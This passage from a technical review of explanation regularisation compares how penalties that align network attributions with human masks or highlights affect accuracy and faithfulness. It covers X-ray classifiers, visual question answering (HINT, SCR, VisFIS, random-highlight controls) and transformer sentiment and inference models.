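| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The ordinary pneumonia network's AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing, so the network mostly ranked patients by the direction of the X-rays. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but its attributions overlapped the masks less than the ordinary network's did. GradMask had the best overlap on this task when Viviano and colleagues measured it with input gradients (0.17, against 0.10 for ordinary training), but its AUC was no better than chance. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures. The shuffled copies gave the highest average AUC there but barely changed the overlap.

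The masks helped only when the test data differed from the training data. In versions of the tasks without the planted shortcut, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task and 0.76 on the pneumonia task. GradMask scored about the same, though it improved the heart maps. ActDiff scored only 0.63 and 0.60.

A mask can fail in this way when the shortcut is also inside it. The direction of the X-rays affects how the whole chest looks, so a network restricted to the lungs might still detect that direction. A network can also learn a useful pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it, which would make its map look worse without making its prediction wrong. Viviano and colleagues did find a strong link between overlap and accuracy on artificial images where the shortcut was a box in one corner. A map is therefore more informative when the artefact is a separate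 object, like a skin patch, than when it changes the whole image.

The study gives a reason to test a corrected network on shifted data even when its map looks right. It doesn't show that maps are useless, because the datasets were small, the shifts were large, and the overlaps on the pneumonia task were all too low for the differences between them to mean much.

### Finding the decisive regions first

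Recent methods try to make the attributions more faithful before penalising them. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen and colleagues divide an image into 50 regions and search for a small set that supports the prediction. With m for the network's confidence, as in the erasure tests, the score of a set S is

$$F(S) = m(S) + 1 - m(x \setminus S)$$

This score equals 1 plus comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so the search directly optimizes performance on both erasure tests. It adds one region at a time, choosing whichever raises the score most, and stops after at most ten regions.

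The penalty depends on the order in which the regions were selected. If the top region lies outside the human mask, the loss includes that region's score. For each later region outside the mask, the loss includes only the amount by which that region raised the score of the set. Suppose the top region is grass behind a dog. The network's confidence is 60% when it is given only the grass and 70% when the grass is removed, so the penalty is 0.6 + (1 − 0.7) = 0.9. If a later background region raises the set's score from 1.2 to 1.3, it adds 0.1. Background that the search never selects adds no penalty, whereas the gradient penalty acts on every masked pixel. To save time, Chen and colleagues apply the penalty only at every tenth training step, and only to images that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence.

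Two controls for the method used the same masks to remove or replace backgrounds, without an attribution penalty. Averaged over three networks and two collections of everyday photographs, accuracy was 68.6% with the penalty and 67.6% and 67.4% with the controls. Much of the method's benefit therefore comes from the masks, and the penalty adds about one percentage point. The test photographs were similar to the training ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks would stay accurate without a shortcut.

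Chen and colleagues also trained an agent to tap buttons on Android screens, using boxes around the right buttons as masks. It succeeded on 89.2% of tasks, compared with 84.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 87.7% for reinforcement learning that rewarded correct taps. These percentages are consistent with 58, 55 and 57 successes out of 65, so the differences may come from very few tasks. Reinforcement learning improved the tapping but made the attributions agree less often with the boxes, so the two measures again did not improve together.

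*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search without human masks. The program finds regions whose removal moves the prediction towards a competing class, replaces them with a mixture of blurred and averaged content, and adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This is meant to make the network use more of the available evidence, so that it can still recognise a swan when the head is hidden. With one network trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ordinary photographs and from 31.6% to 49.7% on drawings and other renditions. Most of the gain came from how the regions were filled, since the same search without the blurred and averaged content reached only 72.4% and 34.8%.

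Without a mask, this method cannot distinguish an artefact from a lesion. If the search selects the patch in a benign skin photograph and blurs it, the network learns to recognise the lesion as benign without the patch. If the search selects the lesion, the altered photograph still shows the patch, but the lesion is blurred and the label is still benign. The program keeps an altered image only if the network still classifies it correctly, and a network that relies on the patch would classify this one correctly. Training on it would then strengthen that reliance.

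## Questions about pictures: when random highlights work as well as human ones

In visual question answering (VQA), a network receives an image and a question about it, then picks an answer from a list of a thousand or more. The best-known shortcut is to guess from the question alone, which often works. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that about 40% of the questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so networks tend to give that answer whatever the picture shows. Masking part of the image can't remove this shortcut, as it can with a coloured patch beside a mole, because the shortcut is in the question. Researchers have instead used highlights to make networks more sensitive to the relevant objects, hoping that the networks would then depend less on the wording of the question.

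The usual test is VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), which rearranges an existing dataset. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2020), VQA-CP's creators sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped them by type and answer, and assigned each group at random to the training set or the test set. The most common answer to "what sport" questions might then be "tennis" in training but "volleyball" in the test, so a network that has learned to guess from the question will do badly.

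### Two ways to use the highlights

Most of the experiments use a network called UpDn. An object detector finds up to 36 regions in the image and describes each with a list of numbers. UpDn uses the question to give each region an attention weight, averages the descriptions with these weights, and combines the result with the question to score the answers. Its final layers can still score answers from the question alone, so good attention weights do not guarantee that the picture affects the answer.

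Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, therefore supervised gradients instead of attention. Their highlights came from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred picture with a question and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. These covered about 6% of the dataset. If E_in is the average human attention inside region k and E_out the average outside it, the region's human importance is

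$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

The network's importance for the region, α_k, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers describing it. Human scores lie between 0 and 1 while gradients can have any size, so HINT compares only the rankings. Its loss is

$$\sum_{(j,k)\ \text{misranked}} |\alpha_j - \alpha_k| + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

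where λ multiplies the task loss instead of the penalty. Suppose the human scores for some bananas, the market stall and the sky are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the network's gradients are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The network wrongly ranks the bananas below the stall and below the sky, so the ranking loss is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It ranks the stall above the sky, as people do, so that pair adds nothing.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to the attention weights left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain this difference by comparing gradients and attention with occlusion, which hides one region at a time. The rank correlation with occlusion was 0.48 for gradients but only 0.10 for attention, so attention was a poor indicator of which regions affected the answer. HINT also raised the rank correlation between the network's gradients and the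 human scores on new images, from −0.09 to 0.18.

Wu and Mooney noticed that a network can be sensitive to the right object and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", the more common answer in training, although the banana in the picture influenced that answer most. Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), has two losses. Let S(a, v) be the summed gradient of answer a with respect to region v, let a* be the correct answer, and let I be a set of regions likely to include the relevant object. The first loss is

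$$\min_{v_i \in I} \sum_{v_j \notin I} \max\big(S(a^*, v_j) - S(a^*, v_i),\, 0\big)$$

It is zero when at least one region in the set influences the correct answer as much as every region outside it. This asks for less than HINT does, since the order of the other regions doesn't matter. Call the region that gives the minimum v*. The other loss acts on a set B of up to five wrong answers that the network prefers to the correct one:

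$$\sum_{a \in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a^*, v^*)\big)$$

Minimising it makes the banana count less towards "hot dog" and more towards "banana". The weight w(a) is small when the wrong answer is close in meaning to the right one, as "cattle" is to "cow".

SCR reached 49.5% on VQA-CP when Wu and Mooney took the relevant objects from people's written explanations, and 49.2% with the same attention maps that HINT used. The share of test questions where the network gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to v* than the right one fell from 35.5% to 19.6%. But SCR also reached 48.5% when the objects were chosen using only the nouns in the question and answer, so almost nine of the ten points gained didn't require human explanations.

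### Highlighting the wrong objects

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, trained both methods with deliberately wrong highlights. "Grounding" means basing the answer on the relevant part of the picture. For irrelevant highlights, they subtracted each human score from 1, so the least relevant region became the most important. For random ones, they drew every score uniformly between 0 and 1, either once or again on each pass through the data.

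The table gives average percentage accuracy over five runs. The last column is for networks trained and tested on VQA v2, the standard dataset that VQA-CP rearranges.

| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | VQA v2, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human highlights | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant highlights | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
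| HINT, new random highlights each pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human highlights | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant highlights | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, new random highlights each pass | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Zero-answer penalty, no highlights | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

HINT scored 48.1% and SCR scored 49.1% when the random highlights stayed the same throughout training. None of the differences between human, irrelevant and random highlights was statistically significant on the test questions.

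The last row is a method that Shrestha and colleagues designed to disturb training without using the image. UpDn gives each possible answer its own probability, and the penalty pushes all of these towards zero, including that of the correct answer:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, a) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for separate yes-or-no predictions. The vector p contains the predicted probabilities, a contains the correct targets, and λ is 1. The result in the table comes from applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions.

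It isn't obvious why this should help. If an answer is right for a fraction a of similar questions, the loss is lowest when the network gives that answer a probability of a/(1 + λ), which is half of a when λ = 1. If "no" is right for 70% of such questions and "yes" for 30%, the best outputs are 0.35 and 0.15, and the network still answers "no". A network flexible enough to reach this minimum everywhere would therefore give the same answers as before. The benefit probably arises during training, before the network reaches the minimum. The penalty pushes each answer's score down in proportion to its current probability, so the scores of the most common training answers fall fastest at first. Shrestha and colleagues measured their results after eight passes through the training data at a low learning rate.

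### Does it follow that the networks are not grounded?

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that HINT and SCR helped by making networks rely less on which answers were common in training, rather than by making them use the picture better. This is plausible on VQA-CP because, as Teney and colleagues point out, its test answers are roughly the inverse of its training answers. If "no" is right for 70% of yes-or-no questions in training and 30% in the test, always answering "no" scores 30% on the test, tossing a coin scores 50%, and always answering "yes" scores 70%. UpDn's accuracy on the yes-or-no test questions was 41.1%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. HINT raised this to 65.2% with human highlights and 67.1% with new random ones, but hardly changed accuracy on other kinds of question.

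Teney and colleagues also found that most methods used the test set to choose their settings, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. Choosing settings this way favours whichever ones best reverse the training answers. Some of their deliberately useless methods, including one that draws answers at random, beat the best published results on some types of question.

The random highlights show that the content of the human ones did not produce the overall gain, but the human highlights may still have taught the networks something, because the results differed by type of question. On questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, SCR scored 48.0% with human highlights and 45.1% with random ones, compared with 47.2% for UpDn alone. On yes-or-no questions, SCR did better with random highlights, scoring 74.7% compared with 70.3% for human ones, and the two differences cancelled out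 in the overall score. HINT also did better with human highlights on the first type of question, but by only 0.6 points.

The fall in training accuracy is weaker evidence than Shrestha and colleagues suggest. They argue that a grounded network should improve on both training and test questions. But a network that stops using a shortcut will lose training accuracy whenever the intended feature is less reliable than the shortcut, as in the two-feature example where x₁ was right only 80% of the time. Training accuracy should therefore fall under either explanation. The zero-answer penalty is stronger evidence, because it matched the gain without any information about where to look.

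Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small improvement on VQA v2, from 62.9% to 63.4%, after fine-tuning on all the training questions. But when Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned only on questions with highlights, as researchers do on VQA-CP, accuracy fell steadily during training. They take this as further evidence that the methods weaken the training prior. That prior is useful on VQA v2 because the test answers follow the same pattern as the training answers.

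HINT did improve grounding somewhat. On VQA-CP, the rank correlation with human attention was 0.10 for HINT with human highlights, about 0.05 with random ones and 0.01 for UpDn alone. However, in 70% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three that people had found most relevant. For SCR the figure was 80%, and its correlation with the human scores was higher after training on irrelevant highlights than on relevant ones. Any improvement in grounding was too small to explain a gain of eight or nine points.

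These results show that the two losses didn't need correct highlights on a test where almost any weakening of the training prior raises the score. They don't show that highlights are useless for VQA. Random controls also don't always work as well as real information. The random gene network, for instance, gave no significant gain in predicting drug response.

### Four objectives and a random control

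Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, looked for a method that would fail with random highlights. They divide the objects in each image into relevant and irrelevant ones, and hide an object by replacing every number in its description with −1. Let x_e be the input with only the relevant objects visible, and x_u the input with only the irrelevant ones. VisFIS adds four objectives to the task loss:

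$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \text{CE}(f(x_e), y) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\Vert\, f(x_u))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \lVert \hat g_u \rVert_1 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = 1 - \cos(g, e)$$

The sufficiency objective is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on an image with only the relevant objects, which trains the network to answer correctly from those objects alone. The uncertainty objective trains the network to give all answers equal probability when only irrelevant objects remain. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The invariance objective penalises the attributions of irrelevant objects, much like the loss of Ross and colleagues. The alignment objective rewards a small angle between all the attributions, g, and the human scores, e. Here ĝ is g scaled to length 1, and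 the attributions are plain gradients.

All four objectives favor the intended feature in the two-feature model. In this table, the input is (1, 1), the highlight is on x₁, and hiding a feature sets it to 0.

| Objective | Weights (0, 4) | Weights (2, 2) | Weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Uncertainty | 1.33 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Invariance | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Alignment | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |

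Sufficiency and uncertainty change the network's input. Invariance and alignment act on its attributions instead, so the gradients may look right only at the training images.

Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS with UpDn on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes with exact masks. GQA has photographs with questions generated from detailed annotations, and VQA-HAT has the photographs and human attention maps that HINT used. For each dataset, they made a test set with a different distribution of answers from the training data, but chose their settings on data like the training data. They left out the yes-or-no and number questions on VQA-HAT. Figures are percentage accuracy on the shifted test sets.

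| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden, no highlights | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random highlights | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

HINT and SCR lost nearly all their advantage under these conditions, which supports Shrestha and colleagues' account of the earlier gains. VisFIS did better than UpDn on every dataset and improved accuracy on unshifted questions by 1.2 to 3.0 points. With LXMERT, a pretrained transformer, the gain on shifted CLEVR-XAI questions was only 1.1 points, and HINT achieved most of it.

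The control with random highlights is easier to beat than it looks, because it hides the same random objects throughout training. The network must learn to answer many questions without seeing the objects they are about. This is likely to hurt its performance, and a method that suffers from bad highlights doesn't necessarily gain from good ones. The row with random objects hidden is a fairer comparison. It hides different objects each time and uses no human information, yet it accounts for 2.3 points of VisFIS's 7.0-point gain on CLEVR-XAI, so the human highlights account for at most the other 4.7.

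Ying and colleagues also randomised the highlights for one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when the highlights for sufficiency were random, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. It rose slightly, to 44.2%, when those for invariance were random. So invariance, the part of VisFIS closest to the original gradient penalty, gained nothing from correct highlights when the other three objectives had them.

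VisFIS also made the network's attributions agree less with the human scores. The rank correlation on CLEVR-XAI fell from 0.29 for UpDn to 0.23, even though accuracy rose. Across the trained models, accuracy was only weakly related to agreement with the human scores. For individual questions, the relationship depended on how faithful the attributions were, as measured by erasure tests. When the attributions were most faithful, the network answered about 90% of questions correctly if they agreed best with people's, and about 12.5% if they agreed worst. When the attributions were least faithful, agreement made almost no difference to accuracy.

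This correlation may partly reflect which questions are easy, but it suggests that agreement with human highlights is informative only when the attributions reflect what the network uses. Even so, faithfulness and plausibility didn't help Ying and colleagues predict which models would do well on shifted data. Accuracy on ordinary test data correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted data, and adding the two measures left the correlation at 0.86.

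### What the detector missed

Highlights may also fail because they point to objects that are missing or misidentified in the network's input. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that the object detector's output contained all the relevant information for only 30% of the GQA training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for another animal, a highlight on that region trains the network to answer "cow" from the wrong description. Researchers usually convert highlights into regions by location alone. This method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them had the right content.

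Reich and Schultz corrected the training inputs by adding missing objects and fixing wrong descriptions. They then tested UpDn on shifted questions with the detector's ordinary output, keeping only the questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. The columns show which training inputs they used and how they assigned the highlights. Figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Detector's output, by location | Corrected inputs, by location | Corrected inputs, by location and content |
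|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Attention alignment | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

Correcting the inputs helped by 6.6 points even without highlights. Highlights then added as much as 6.3 points more, compared with at most 1.7 on the original inputs. The last two columns differ only in the highlights, and all four methods did better with the more accurate ones, which is direct evidence that the content of a highlight can matter. Attention alignment, which Selvaraju and colleagues had dismissed, now did better than HINT.

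The corrections relied on GQA's detailed annotations, which most datasets lack. The experiment therefore shows how much highlights could help with a near-perfect object detector, and partly explains why they helped so little before.

### Right answers without the relevant object

A test can measure the benefit of grounding only if networks need grounding to pass it. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) introduced a measure in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* that counts an answer as grounded if the network relies on the relevant objects to produce it. Reich and Schultz (2024) used this measure in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* to check whether tests require grounding. They argue that a correct answer should require both grounding and correct reasoning, so in an ideal test almost no ungrounded answers would be correct.

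The existing tests were far from this. On a version of GQA with shifted answers, UpDn got 44.6% of the questions right, but two-thirds of its correct answers were not grounded. On the unshifted version, 71% of its correct answers were not grounded. VQA-CP and two other shifted tests had the same problem. Grounding and accuracy can therefore improve independently on these tests, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed.

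For a stricter test, Reich and Schultz took questions whose answer is an object's name and changed the object but not the question. If the original answer was "cat", they edited the cat's description to make it a dog, a bird or another animal, with up to ten versions per question. A network that guesses from the question or the rest of the scene will get most of these wrong. UpDn's accuracy was 16.3%, and fewer than a quarter of its correct answers were ungrounded.

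They then trained UpDn on corrected inputs, as in their other study, without changing the mix of answers or penalising attributions. Accuracy on the edited questions rose to 64.4%, and less than 5% of the correct answers were ungrounded. On the original versions of the same questions, accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%, so an ordinary test would have shown almost none of the improvement. Three other networks improved in the same way.

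The edited test is somewhat artificial because the networks received each object's name, attributes and position as word embeddings and coordinates, rather than pixels or the usual visual features. Changing a cat to a dog meant swapping words in a list. The results show that networks can learn to look up the relevant object when the list is reliable, but recognising that object in a photograph is a separate problem.

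### Testing the objectives separately

VisFIS combines two objectives that alter the input with two that constrain attributions, so its overall result doesn't show which kind changes what a network relies on. Dembinsky and colleagues tested all four separately on their images of clothing with planted patches, backgrounds and colour casts. The sufficiency objective, which uses images with the background removed, gave the largest gains in accuracy, up to 4.8 points on average. The invariance and alignment objectives, which penalise gradients, gained at most 1.6 points but made the attributions more plausible. The uncertainty objective rarely helped.

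The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and the gains were largest at 95%. Without a planted shortcut, none of the objectives made much difference. Combining all four improved some of the patch results but often gave smaller gains than the best single objective. The combination may work better than these results suggest, because Dembinsky and colleagues reused the strengths (λ) they had chosen for each objective alone. They chose each λ by its accuracy on the test images with randomly assigned shortcuts, so all the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

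Ying and colleagues had found something different on CLEVR-XAI, where alignment alone gained 4.8 points on the shifted test and sufficiency alone gained 4.1. The location of the shortcut may be one reason. Showing only the clothing completely removes a patch or a background, but hiding irrelevant objects in a VQA image leaves the question intact, and the network can still guess from it. The inputs also differ, and an attribution for one of about fifteen detected objects may be more meaningful than one for a single pixel.

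To measure reliance on the shortcut more directly, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. An ordinary convolutional network was more accurate with the patch alone than with the clothing alone, even when the patch had matched the class in only half of the training images. Sufficiency produced the most consistent shift towards the clothing, especially for patches and strongly predictive backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller, less consistent effects. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut-only images, but often lowered it on the clothing-only images too.

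Sufficiency trains on the same kind of image that this test uses, with clothing on a plain average background, so some of its improvement may come from familiarity with such images. Its higher accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts is better evidence, since those images don't resemble its additional training data in this way.

The improvement in plausibility also depended on which attribution method was used to measure it. Invariance and alignment used plain gradients during training, and the share of attribution on the clothing rose most clearly for gradients and closely related methods. It rose less, and less consistently, for occlusion, LIME and SHAP (which estimates each region's contribution by hiding many combinations of regions). If the networks had simply started using the clothing more, all of these methods should have shown the change.

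Finally, Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by erasing pixels in order of importance. If an attribution map is faithful, the prediction should change quickly when the most important pixels are erased first, and slowly when the least important are. Sufficiency often made the maps less faithful by this measure. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, it improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the clothing, yet faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. Viviano and colleagues had already found with X-rays that better maps need not mean better accuracy.

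The same thing happened when Dembinsky and colleagues used all four objectives against a patch that matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility all improved, but faithfulness fell. They suggest that training had shifted the attributions towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's behaviour, so the maps no longer showed how much the network still used the patch. The ordinary network's maps could score well on faithfulness because they highlighted the patch it was using.

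## Sentiment classifiers: a model can match the highlights without using them

The mismatch between attributions and behaviour on the clothing images can easily arise in text classifiers too, because researchers often guide only the attention weights in a network's last layer and don't constrain the layers below it. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested sentiment classifiers for this mismatch in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. After training, the guided attention matched human highlights much more closely, but most other attribution methods showed little change in the words the classifiers used.

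These classifiers are transformers, like BERT. Each layer uses attention weights to update every token's vector with information from the other tokens. The text starts with a special summary token, and the classifier predicts the label from that token's vector in the top layer.

The usual penalty acts on the summary token's attention in the top layer. If aᵢ is its attention weight for word i, and eᵢ is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other, the loss is

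$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i - d_i|, \qquad d_i = \frac{e_i}{\sum_k e_k}$$

In the four-word review "Gripping plot, Netflix series", the word "Netflix" could be a shortcut if most Netflix productions in the training data have good reviews. An annotator highlights "gripping plot", so the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the attention weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the differences are 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and their mean, the penalty before weighting, is 0.35. The penalty falls to zero if each highlighted word has an attention weight of 0.5.

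Some researchers square the differences, as Eilertsen and colleagues did for hate speech. Others apply the penalty to input × gradient, which multiplies each number in a word's embedding by its gradient and adds up the results.

### Better results on unfamiliar text

*ER-Test* compared these choices on two tasks and six datasets. One task was to classify reviews as positive or negative. The other was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper trained networks on one dataset per task, then tested them on others without further training. The table gives accuracy for reviews and macro F1 for sentence pairs, in per cent, averaged over three runs. The short film reviews and the first set of sentence pairs come from the same sources as the training data.

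| Training | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Long film reviews | Sentence pairs, same source | Sentence pairs, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention, absolute difference | 93.9 | 92.2 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input × gradient, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, ranking | 94.4 | 89.5 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

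The highlights again made little difference on familiar reviews but often helped on unfamiliar text. The type of penalty also mattered. The ranking penalty, which requires only that highlighted words score higher than the others, gave the best result on new sentence pairs but did worse than ordinary training on long film reviews. Some versions in which a separate trained model produced the attributions did worse still, and one scored only 74.7% on long film reviews.

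*ER-Test* also used contrast sets, which contain texts with small edits that change the correct label. With ordinary training, the network classified both the original film review and its edited versions correctly 73.9% of the time. This rose to 81.3% with the attention penalty and 81.5% with input × gradient. For sentence pairs, it rose only from 16.8% to 18.0% and 17.5%, respectively.

The large gain on long film reviews depends on very few runs. The standard deviation for ordinary training was 6.8 points, which is consistent with two runs near 94% and one near 82%. If so, most of the gain came from avoiding one bad run.

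Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, found smaller gains in a more careful experiment that ran each version 25 times. They trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence is about a wet brown dog swimming towards the camera, and the second is about a dog sleeping in his bed. The annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Matching this explanation to the pair marks "dog" in both sentences, "swims" in the first and "sleeping" in the second, so each of the four words gets an attention target of 0.25. Targets from highlights worked about as well as targets from these free-text explanations, and combining the two worked slightly better.

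A known shortcut in this dataset is to guess the label from the second sentence alone. The "hard" pairs in the table are test pairs that a network using only the second sentence gets wrong. As a control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test data | Labels only | Human targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
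| Same source, hard pairs | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| Other sources | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |

Accuracy also rose from 56.8% to 58.4% on pairs designed so that simple rules about sentence structure fail, but not on a very difficult set with longer texts. With DeBERTa, a stronger network, the gain on the original test set was only 0.1 points.

In the control, shuffled targets lowered accuracy, whereas in visual question answering random highlights worked as well as human ones. The content of the highlights therefore seems to have mattered here, although the benefit was less than one point on most tests.

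When Stacey and colleagues guided only three of the twelve attention heads in the top layer, attention also shifted in the layer below, where the share of the summary token's attention on the first sentence rose from 31% to 55%. This fits the larger gain on hard pairs, which require reading both sentences, but it doesn't show that the network relied more on the highlighted words.

### A match in the top layer

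Ferreira and colleagues used the same short film reviews and the same type of network as *ER-Test*, but trained each version 15 times. They guided one attribution method at a time, then measured how well several methods agreed with the highlights. A program made the highlights in this dataset by converting people's sentiment ratings of phrases into masks.

One of the methods they guided was attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), which traces attention through all the layers. Each layer adds new information to a token's existing vector, so rollout averages the layer's attention matrix A with the identity matrix I, which represents what the token already had. It then multiplies the results together:

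$$R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)} \tilde A^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

The summary token's row of R gives the score for each word.

Two other methods, ALTI and DecompX, served only as checks because they were too slow or needed too much memory for training. ALTI also combines information across layers, but uses the vectors as well as the attention weights. DecompX tracks each token's contribution through every component of the network. When Ferreira and colleagues erased words from the input of ordinary classifiers, these two methods identified the influential words best.

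The table shows how well each method agrees with the highlights on held-out short film reviews. The score is the percentage chance that a highlighted word has a higher attribution than an unhighlighted one, so random attributions would score 50.

| Guided method | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
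| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |

Guiding top-layer attention raised the score for top-layer attention by 43 points, DecompX's by 0.3 and ALTI's by 5.5, so it had a small effect on the methods that weren't guided. But when Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement layer by layer, they found a change only in the top layer.

The Netflix review shows how this can happen in a two-layer network. In the top layer, the summary token gives half of its attention to "gripping" and half to "plot", so the penalty is zero. But the top layer reads vectors from the layer below, which may already contain information from other words. Suppose that in the lower layer, "gripping" and "plot" each give 80% of their attention to "Netflix" and 20% to themselves. Their vectors then carry information about "Netflix" to the summary token.

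Rollout can detect this. If the summary token attends only to itself in the lower layer, rollout gives 0.20 to "Netflix", 0.15 each to "gripping" and "plot", and the remaining 0.50 to the summary token. "Netflix" is the most important word by this measure, although its top-layer attention is zero.

The summary token could also attend to "Netflix" directly in the lower layer and pass that information to the top layer in its own vector. The top layer could then attend to "gripping plot" with little effect on the prediction. In both cases, the network would satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

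Ferreira and colleagues also trained networks on the highlight penalty alone, with no sentiment labels. When they applied the penalty to top-layer attention, the attention's agreement with the highlights reached 89.0, but DecompX's agreement was 53.0, lower than for an ordinary classifier. Even a network with nothing else to learn could match the highlights in its top layer without using mainly the highlighted words.

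### Forcing the whole network to match

Guiding rollout or input × gradient should make this harder, since both depend on the whole network. But in ordinary training, neither penalty much changed how well its own method's attributions agreed with the highlights. Ferreira and colleagues chose λ by its effect on the classification loss, which favours a penalty too weak to have much effect on the network. The rollout penalty ended at 0.064, but training on it alone could reduce it to 0.032.

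They therefore made the match a requirement:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{highlights}}(\theta) \le b$$

The bound b is close to the lowest value that training on the penalty alone can reach. During training, the program raises the penalty strength while the highlight loss is above the bound and lowers it when the loss is below. The network can no longer improve its classification by matching the highlights poorly.

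Constraining top-layer attention raised its agreement to 87.6 but left DecompX at 56.8. Constraining rollout raised its agreement to 89.1 and also raised input × gradient to 67.6, ALTI to 87.9 and DecompX to 81.3. On 50 restaurant reviews that the researchers had annotated with help from a language model, DecompX's agreement rose from 60.3 to 67.9. The rollout constraint had apparently changed how the network used the words throughout its layers.

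However, classification became worse. The table shows macro F1 in per cent, averaged over 15 runs. Only the short film reviews come from the same source as the training data.

| Training | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, penalty | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
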